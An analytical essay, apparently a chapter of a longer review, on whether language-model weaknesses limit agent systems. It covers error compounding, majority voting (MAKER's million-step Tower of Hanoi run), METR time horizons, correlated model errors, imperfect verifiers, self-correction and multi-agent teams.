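*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) describes tools and scaffolds as "necessary workarounds rather than optional enhancements". Its opening example is Claude Sonnet 4, which correctly explained how to compare decimals but said 9.11 was larger than 9.9 when asked directly. Zhang holds that a tool works around this weakness without fixing it. That may be true, but a workaround is as useful as a fix to someone who needs to know which number is larger.

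More importantly, Zhang claims that a model needs to recognize when to hand over a calculation, and that current architectures lack this kind of self-monitoring. If so, the model's limit would bind the agent after all, because the agent wouldn't use the calculator. Mainen's encyclopedia test shows that this can happen. Guo and colleagues' tool results suggest that it usually doesn't, at least when the task obviously calls for a tool.

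Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, holds that language models can't plan on their own but can be useful in a loop with verifiers, a design he calls LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, the verifiers check it, and if they report faults, the model tries again. If the verifiers accept only correct plans, every plan that comes out of the loop is correct, however unreliable the model is. A bad model makes the loop slow or makes it end without a plan.

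Kambhampati can therefore accept that the system plans while denying that the model does. But the model's contribution can still be large. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 possible 20-step plans. A verifier checking random plans may never find a correct one, so a model that needs only a few attempts has done most of the searching.

Marcus reads the success of tools as support for hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A code interpreter is symbolic software, so by his account a language model that calls one is a hybrid system, and the system's success shows that the neural network needed the symbolic part. Defenders of language models can reply that the model writes the program and decides when to run it, a description that also fits the system and its test scores.

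Kambhampati's position implies that agents will plan much less reliably where no good verifier exists, as in a negotiation. Marcus's implies that adding symbolic machinery will keep helping more than training the network further. But Marcus's claim can't be proved wrong if every model with any software around it counts as a hybrid, because even a plain chatbot has software that picks each token and adds it to the text.

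### Which system does a score describe?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which adds memory. The improvement is hard to credit to a single part of the system. The Provider Adapter has no planner, verifier or game-specific program, so the higher score isn't evidence for Kambhampati's loop or for symbolic modules. But ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them. Marcus could cite this use of symbols in his favor, though his critics could reply that a neural network produced them.

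The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Keeping earlier work saved the model from redoing it, which fits the analysis by Zhao and colleagues. The Next Web reports that when both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, runs with the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

Since both the score and the cost depended on the harness, anyone claiming that a model can't do something should state the harness, memory, tools and budget as well as the model. In July 2026, OpenAI published a video of GPT-5.6 Sol playing one of the games. The model finished all six levels in OpenAI's own harness, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

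## Do small error rates at each step put long tasks out of reach?

An agent that takes a thousand steps has a thousand chances to make a mistake. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, built a general argument on this against autoregressive language models, meaning models that write one token at a time and base each token on the ones before it. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

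P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If each token has a 1% chance of error (e = 1%), the chance that the whole answer is correct is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun accepts that training can reduce e, but says it can't make e zero and that a real solution would require a different way of generating text.

### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds nothing wrong with the algebra. What he questions is whether real systems, especially ones with a verifier, meet its assumptions. There are three:

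- Equal error rates: every token has the same chance e of going wrong.
- Independence: whether one token goes wrong doesn't depend on the others. LeCun's slides for a seminar at New York University state this assumption openly, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.
- No recovery: once an answer has gone wrong, it stays wrong.

The assumption that every token has the same error rate matters least. If the rates vary but never drop below some fixed positive level, the chance of a correct answer still shrinks to zero as the answer gets longer. But if the rates fall fast enough, the chance levels off above zero. For example, with error rates of 1/4 for the first token, 1/9 for the second, 1/16 for the third and so on, it stays above 50% at any length.

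The result can be very different if errors are not independent. Suppose a model makes mistakes only on the one question in ten that it misunderstands, where it gets each token wrong with probability 10%. Its average error rate per token is still 1%, as before. But it gets 90% of its 100-token answers right, compared with 37% if errors were independent, because all the errors fall in the same few answers.

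The ability to correct errors also removes the exponential decline. If an answer on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and one on the wrong track has a 10% chance of getting back, the probability of being on the right track levels off at about 91%, however long the answer gets. A model that reasons before answering can correct an error by writing that an earlier line was mistaken and starting again from there. It can't do this if the task is to produce a list of moves and every move counts as soon as the model writes it.

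How often models recover is an empirical question, and a LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, has examples on both sides. One contributor describes a chess analysis in which ChatGPT writes that a queen was captured when it wasn't, then treats the capture as a fact, and its later moves turn into nonsense. The first error makes further errors more likely, which is worse than LeCun assumes in his formula. Another contributor replies that a model thinking in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that language models routinely write coherent text thousands of tokens long, but this is weaker evidence because coherent text can still be wrong.

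Even where all three assumptions hold, the formula doesn't fix a maximum length. The chance of success stays above one half until n reaches about 0.69/e:

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

The chess contributor finds this discouraging because halving the error rate is very hard and only doubles the length of a feasible task. Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) drew the opposite lesson in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

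### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues argued that the chance of a correct result falls exponentially as a calculation gets longer. GPT-4's score on three-digit multiplication can't show this because it covers only one length, and another of their results doesn't fit an exponential decline. Their specially trained GPT-3 did very well at multiplying two three-digit numbers but almost always failed when one of the numbers had four digits, although that only raises the number of single-digit products from nine to twelve. If a model with a constant error rate at each step gets 95% of problems right with nine products, it should get about 93% right with twelve. GPT-3 seems to have failed because it had never seen problems of that size, not because small errors added up.

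According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), the models tested on the Tower of Hanoi in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* had a high success rate up to five or six disks, after which it collapsed to zero. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move produces a fairly sudden drop. At that constant rate, a model that solves six disks 90% of the time would solve eight 65% of the time and ten 18% of the time, which is a more gradual decline than the reported collapse.

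One possible reason is that the error rate rises as the text gets longer. Another is that the models stopped trying, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did at nine or more disks. Output limits can also produce a score of zero even when a model makes no errors. Fifteen disks take more than 160,000 tokens at five tokens a move, so a model with a lower limit can't finish. The models also had no code interpreter, so the experiment is evidence only about models writing out the moves themselves.

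### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced the same problem with early computers, whose vacuum tubes often failed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann showed that a long computation can be reliable even if every part of the machine sometimes fails, including the parts that correct errors.

The simplest version carries every signal on three wires. After each stage of the computation, three majority gates each read all three wires and output whatever value at least two of them carry. If each wire is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. If a majority gate also fails with probability ε, its output is wrong with probability

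ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε = 1%, a first vote reduces the error rate on the wires from 5% to 1.7%, and a second reduces it to 1.1%. The rate then settles at about 1.03%, however many votes follow, provided the stages between them add no errors of their own. Above ε = 1/6, voting can't remove errors as fast as they arise, and the signal is gradually lost. Von Neumann got the error below that of a single gate by using bundles of thousands of wires instead of three.

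To make a long task more reliable, majority voting has to happen during the computation. In a chain of 100 steps, each right 99% of the time, a single run gives a correct result 37% of the time. Running the whole chain three times gives at least two correct results only 30% of the time. Running each step three times and taking a majority vote before the next step, with a perfect vote counter, gives a correct final result 97% of the time.

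### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, applied this idea to language models in November 2025. Their system, MAKER, solves the Tower of Hanoi as follows:

1. Software sends the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It asks for the next move and the position after it.
2. The software throws away any reply that runs past 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again.
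3. It keeps asking until one reply has k more votes than any other.
4. It sends the winning position to a new call, which sees none of the earlier text.

Starting a fresh call for each move keeps the text short and makes voting practical. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a million-step task at 99% accuracy per move would then cost more than ten thousand times as much as with one move per call.

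#### How far the votes have to lead

Suppose a reply is correct with probability p and there is only one possible wrong reply. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct reply k ahead, and swap every vote. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong reply k ahead. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the correct version is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every sequence has such a mirror image, so the vote picks the correct reply with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For all s steps to be right, the probability is

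p_full = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

At p = 0.99, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. A million steps then give:

| Required lead k | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^−4365 |
| 2 | about 5 × 10^−45 |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 99% |

When the required lead, k, is 1, the system accepts the first reply and LeCun's formula applies. Each extra vote required makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At k = 4, the system needs only about 4.1 valid replies per step.

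The formula also shows that voting fails if p is below one half and there is a single wrong alternative, because requiring a larger lead then makes the wrong reply more likely to win. With several wrong alternatives, the correct reply has to be more common than any of them. This has to be true at every step, because a single step where the model usually gives the same wrong reply can spoil the whole run.

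#### The run

Meyerson and colleagues chose 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, and set k = 3. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering. The system made no errors. The model got about one in 1,000 of its shorter replies wrong, so without voting its chance of making every move correctly would have been around 10^−456.

Discarding long or badly formatted replies mattered because the errors weren't fully independent. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong much more often when the software accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies made these double errors less frequent, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

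The researchers divided the task into single moves and included in every prompt a strategy that works for any even number of disks. They say plainly that they were testing execution, not the ability to find a method. They also describe the run as solving a problem that no single agent can solve, which is true only if the agent has no tools.

The run is still a counterexample to LeCun's conclusion, because the model wrote one token at a time with an error rate above zero, yet the whole system took more than a million dependent steps without a mistake. It is still unclear how many useful tasks people or models can divide up like this. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose and vote on ways to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, and they call the results promising.

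### Do agents have a half-life?

Most real tasks don't come divided into steps, but researchers can test the idea of a constant error rate on whole tasks. METR, a research organization in Berkeley, gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each one takes a human expert. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent itself may need much less time than a person.

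Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then (1/2)^(t/T), where the half-life T is its 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day-long task half the time completes a two-day task a quarter of the time. One would expect this pattern if tasks were long chains of subtasks and agents rarely recovered from failing one.

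Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The figures below are from METR's original task suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 56 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

When Ord wrote, he had only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result, which was within the margin of error. The other two results fit the half-life model much worse. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the model predicts a factor of 3.1.

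The estimate for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But even the low end gives a predicted 80% horizon of 35 minutes. According to another LessWrong discussion, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, the model completed about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to sixteen. A constant chance of failure per minute cannot produce a higher success rate on longer tasks. The two-to-four-hour tasks were mostly in cybersecurity, so the kind of task probably mattered more than its length.

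#### A falling failure rate

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in which the probability of success is exp(−(t/λ)^κ). Ord's model is the special case where κ = 1. When κ is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. He took this to mean that agents get more reliable as a task goes on, and people even more so.

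Ord was convinced and withdrew the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The new curve doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5 either. With κ = 0.6, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, and matching the measured 27 minutes requires a κ of about 0.48. But Hamilton's estimate of κ for Opus 4.5 is close to those for other models, which Ord says puzzles him.

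The uncertainty is much larger for work that has to be right nearly every time. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under Hamilton's curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

A falling failure rate across a set of tasks doesn't show that agents recover from mistakes. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, with a constant failure rate in each group. The agent then completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If all the tasks shared a single constant failure rate, it would complete under 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it completes 25%, nearly all of them from the easier group. The failure rate seems to fall only because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, which leaves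 mostly easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

### What repeated runs show

Running an agent on the same task several times helps show whether its failures come from random slips or from tasks it can't do. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs of a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. So a 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and only partly random slips.

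Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned this into a test. He proved that even a perfectly measured success curve like METR's can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, because a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Running the same task twice can help. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding on both runs of a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task, even when tasks vary in difficulty. If the rate falls, succeeding on both one-hour runs is less likely than succeeding once on the two-hour task, and if it rises, it is more likely.

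In METR's data, succeeding twice at a task tends to be easier than succeeding once at a task twice as long. For the five strongest models in the original suite, two successes on a one-hour task were typically about as likely as one success on a 1.3-hour task. Zhao's analysis found no good evidence for any model that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and for these five it pointed to a rising rate. On METR's newer suite, the result depends on how METR got the human completion times, and it disappears for tasks that METR timed with actual people.

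If the rate does rise within a task, mistakes may be making later mistakes more likely, as in the chess example. But the same pattern would appear if difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time the task takes a human. Zhao says that METR's data can't distinguish these explanations, and that doing so would take experiments with the same task at several lengths. His paper is an unreviewed preprint, and its test assumes, among other things he couldn't check, that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty.

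### How far the horizons have moved

LeCun's argument allows e to fall, and on METR's tasks failures have become much rarer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, puts the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon grew 91-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, in less than three years. Since 2024, it has doubled about every 89 days.

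The most recent figures are the least certain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of them and estimated the rest. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

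Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. He is right that a firm can't use it to decide which jobs it can safely leave to an agent. But the GPT-5 runs show that agents are already reliable on some tasks of a given length and almost always fail on others, so the practical problem is often to know in advance which tasks they can do reliably.

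Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that few of METR's tasks are "punishing", and METR acknowledges this. On most of them, an agent can make a mistake, notice it and try something else. Kwa and colleagues compared transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at this than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Horizons could be much shorter on tasks where one bad step, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone.

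MAKER's method handles mistakes that can't be undone, but it needs steps that somebody can specify in advance. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, so nobody can write out the steps beforehand. It may also be unclear whether two votes are for the same next step.

Everyday work may be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates from company data that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% success on METR tasks of about four hours. Part of the gap exists because an expert working on a familiar project can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires, so the same task counts as shorter. Naam thinks much of the rest is because real work is messier. If he is right, an error rate per minute measured on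 tidy tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent can work on messy ones.

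## When do votes, checkers and extra agents fail to lift a limit?

Voting among a model's answers fails wherever the most common answer is wrong, and adding votes doesn't help there. MAKER avoided this problem in its million-move Tower of Hanoi run. If the model's most common answer had been wrong at one step in 100,000, a million-step task would have contained about ten such steps, and the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 22,000.

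Adding votes can also raise a test score at first and then lower it. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 60 easier ones it is right 80% of the time, and on 40 harder ones it is right 40% of the time. With one answer per question, it scores 64% on average. A majority vote among seven answers raises that to about 70%. With many more votes, the score falls toward 60%, because the majority is almost always right on the easier questions and almost always wrong on the harder ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites work from 2024 that found scores can rise and then fall as model calls are added, depending on the mix of easy and hard questions.

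### Programs that fail together

Software engineers also hoped that voting would make programs more reliable. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, independently of each other, the majority fails on about three inputs in a million. But if all three fail on the same one input in 10,000, the majority fails on at least 100 in a million. Redundant hardware works well against wear because parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this doesn't mean design mistakes in software are independent too.

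Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran each version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

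Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight versions failed together. One version from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a version from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of those tests. By chance, these two would be expected to fail together less than once.

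About half the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result after rounding. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also works. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for either mistake. In a later analysis of the same programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent such shared failures.

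Knight and Leveson concluded from their experiment only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, and that more versions might make up the difference. Supporters of the method criticized the study, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The other long-standing objection was cost. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models write code cheaply.

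### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
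| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when both their companies and architectures differed. This makes it harder to get independent opinions by combining the best models available.

Random choice may be too low a baseline for agreement, since some wrong answers would seem right to anyone. Mistakes in the answer key could also add to the agreement, because two models that correctly answer a mislabeled question both count as wrong. But a vote still fails when models share an error because the wrong answer seems right.

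In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If errors were independent, a majority vote among 15 models that were each right 80% of the time would be right more than 99% of the time.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper takes this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. That seems too generous, because on questions with four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

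### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

With a verifier, one correct answer can be enough even if the model usually gets the question wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) measured coverage, or pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *VerifiAgent* (2025) summarizes the result as coverage growing with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each tenfold increase in samples adds about the same amount of coverage. A proof checker can turn this coverage into solved problems because it accepts only valid proofs.

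Most verifiers accept some wrong answers. Suppose a share α of the samples is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a share ε of the wrong ones. Then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. With ε = 1%, it gives:

| Samples that are right | Average number of samples until the verifier accepts one | Accepted answers that are wrong |
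|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 91% |

More sampling makes the verifier more likely to accept an answer, but it doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. An answer found after many attempts deserves less trust, because a long search suggests that the problem is hard for the model, and the table shows that a larger share of accepted answers is wrong on hard problems.

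Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. They used each benchmark's own unit tests as the verifier, then a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs worked. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One program that turned decimals into whole numbers was accepted because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

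Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For many of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so the models can't catch up with GPT-4o by sampling more, at least with the same tests as the verifier.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if accepting a wrong program does harm. If that harm is four times the benefit of a correct program, accepting programs is worthwhile only when fewer than 20% of them are wrong. With this ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free. The first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks, and further attempts go mainly to hard ones, where false acceptances are more common.

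This ceiling depends on the verifier as much as on the model. Stroebl and colleagues found that the effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling even with the same model. The models tested are from 2024 and earlier, but the arithmetic applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

Later work supports the basic finding and looks for ways to improve the verifier:

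- *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* again found the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false acceptances, on three coding benchmarks.
- *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which uses the formula above, had human experts recheck accepted answers to mathematics problems. More of them were wrong on problems that had taken more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the errors.
- *T1* (2025) proved, for a simplified case with two possible answers, that a verifier which rejects more wrong answers makes the final choice more accurate. It proposes using tools to do the rejecting.
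- *FUSE* (2026) combines several imperfect verifiers, and notes that how good a verifier is can vary from one question to the next.

When the verifier is a language model, it may share the errors it is supposed to catch. Kim, Garg and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. They also marked down stronger models for correctly answering questions that they got wrong themselves.

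### Can a model check its own work?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after reviewing it. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) summarizes the study as showing that performance dropped on every benchmark tested.

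A review can easily make answers worse. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 answers right, then changes one answer in ten without being able to tell which are right. It spoils eight right answers and fixes at most two wrong ones.

Reasoning models are a partial exception. *FoE* (2026) classified what happened when these models reflected on errors. Before reaching a first solution, the models corrected the error in 67.1% of the cases studied, and in most of the rest they only appeared to correct it. When they went on to write further solutions, real corrections were no longer the most common outcome.

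Two other studies found that checks after the first answer achieve little. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models and found that most of their later reflections repeated the first answer, and that answer largely determined whether the final one was right. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, all by changing the formatting.

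So the claim that language models can't correct their own reasoning is now too strong, but a reasoning model's check of its finished answer is still weak evidence that the answer is right. The type of check may matter. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* also cut off the model's reasoning after a wrong answer and asked the model to find the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and change its strategy. This could correct wrong answers that ordinary self-checking had not.

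### When do more agents help?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams. The researchers, from Google and MIT, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. With one model unavailable for two of the benchmarks, this gave 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and the same total budget of reasoning tokens. There were four kinds of team:

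- Independent: the agents work alone, and the software joins their outputs together without a vote.
- Centralized: a lead agent hands out subtasks and checks the results.
- Decentralized: the agents debate until they reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the others, who can also talk to each other.

The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change in that score for two of the teams.

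| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

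Using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all benchmarks and all four kinds of team. Decentralized teams did better than a single agent on BrowseComp-Plus (+9%) and Workbench (+6%), but no kind of team helped on PlanCraft.

Crafting an item in Minecraft doesn't divide well among agents, unlike financial analysis, where one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A centralized team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. The team's messages used up tokens that the agents needed for the task.

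Because the budget was fixed, the losses don't show that a team with more tokens would also fail. Extra tokens cost money, though. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the tokens used per agent in building web applications fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. It measured token use, not whether the applications worked.

Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent scores above about 45%. They call this their most robust result, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The threshold comes from an interaction in their statistical model between the single agent's score and the number of agents. This interaction is no longer significant once they account for results from the same benchmark not being independent. The single agent's score by itself remains significant, but this mainly shows that teams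 also do well on the tasks that one agent does well on. The threshold matched the results in 94% of 16 further cases, but each used only 20 tasks.

They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized ones. These are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

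Mixing different models in one team didn't reliably help in a small trial on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the stronger model. Decentralized mixed teams gained two points, but Kim, Gu and colleagues credit most of that gain to the stronger model.

### What the added part has to contribute

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a check is worth. When a check accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right go up by a factor of

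P(accept | right) / P(accept | wrong).

In the example of a model that is right 1% of the time, the odds that an answer is right start at 1 to 99. The verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, which multiplies the odds by 100 and makes them about even. A second verifier of the same quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, multiplies the odds by 100 again, so about 99% of the answers that both accept are right. But running the same unit tests a second time leaves the odds unchanged, because they accept the same wrong programs.

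The same calculation applies to votes and self-checks. Another vote helps little if the voter shares the misconception behind the first one, and a review helps little if the model repeats its earlier reasoning, because neither adds independent information about whether the answer is right.

"Information" has a broader meaning here than in the data processing inequality, which is about access to facts and ignores limits on computation. A proof checker has no facts about a theorem that the model lacks, but its verdict is still useful because the model can't reliably work out whether its proof is valid. A model can sometimes get the same benefit by checking its answer with a different method, such as substituting a solution back into the equation.

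A lack of new information explains only part of the agent results. The finance agents read different documents, so each could add something, while the agent that checked the Minecraft inventory added nothing. But a helper that adds nothing should leave the score unchanged, and on PlanCraft the teams scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. That loss comes from coordination itself, which can make a team worse than one agent even when its members have something new to contribute.

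## Does the training method set a ceiling on the trained system?

Some critics hold that by the time developers add verifiers, tools and extra agents to a model, the training method has already fixed how good the model can get. They say that predicting text teaches only imitation, that reinforcement learning adds nothing to the base model, that a reward carries too little information, or that models trained on model output degrade. Experiments support most of these claims under particular conditions but do not establish a general ceiling.

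### Learning to predict the next token

The goal of predicting human text doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, although training may not get the model beyond them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the factors from the product has to factor a large number.

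Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a simple task that models fail to learn when trained to predict the next token. They accept that a next-token predictor can in principle represent any pattern of text, since the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. They are concerned with teacher forcing, a feature of training in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else.

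In their task, several paths leave a starting point and only one of them reaches the goal. For example, the prompt might list the links 4→9, 7→5, 9→2 and 4→7 and ask for the route from 4 to 5. The answer is 4, 7, 5. Working backward makes this easy, because only one link leads to 5 and only one leads to 7. But training goes wrong as follows:

1. After the first step, every point has only one link leading onward. Given the correct 7, the model can predict 5 by looking up the link that starts with 7, without any planning.
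2. The model learns this shortcut quickly, and the later tokens then teach it nothing more.
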